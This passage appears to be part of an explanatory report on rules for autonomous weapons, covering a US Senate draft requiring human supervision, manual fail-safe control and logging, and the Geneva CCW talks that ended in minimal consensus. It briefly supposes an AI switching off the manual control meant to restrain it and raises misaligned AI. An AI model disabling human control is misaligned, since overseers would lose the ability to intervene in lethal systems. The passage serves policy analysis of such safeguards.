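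Congress has considered putting stronger rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for fiscal year 2027 that would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind how they select targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

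Manual control would deny an AI the second condition, as long as the AI could not switch that control off. The records could help investigators find out whether a strange attack was an accident. However, the testing office that would check these weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress.

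### The Geneva conference

International rules could reassure states that their rivals are accepting the same limits. In November 2026, the 128 member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They reached only a minimal consensus, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

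A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text kept getting weaker until the early hours of November 21. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

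Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Løvold, who favors a treaty, thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

The talks are mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for attacks, but limits on where and how long a weapon may operate could also help guard against misaligned AI. The expert group's latest report covers human control before and during deployment, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that it leaves a gap for weapons operating where nobody can observe them. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.
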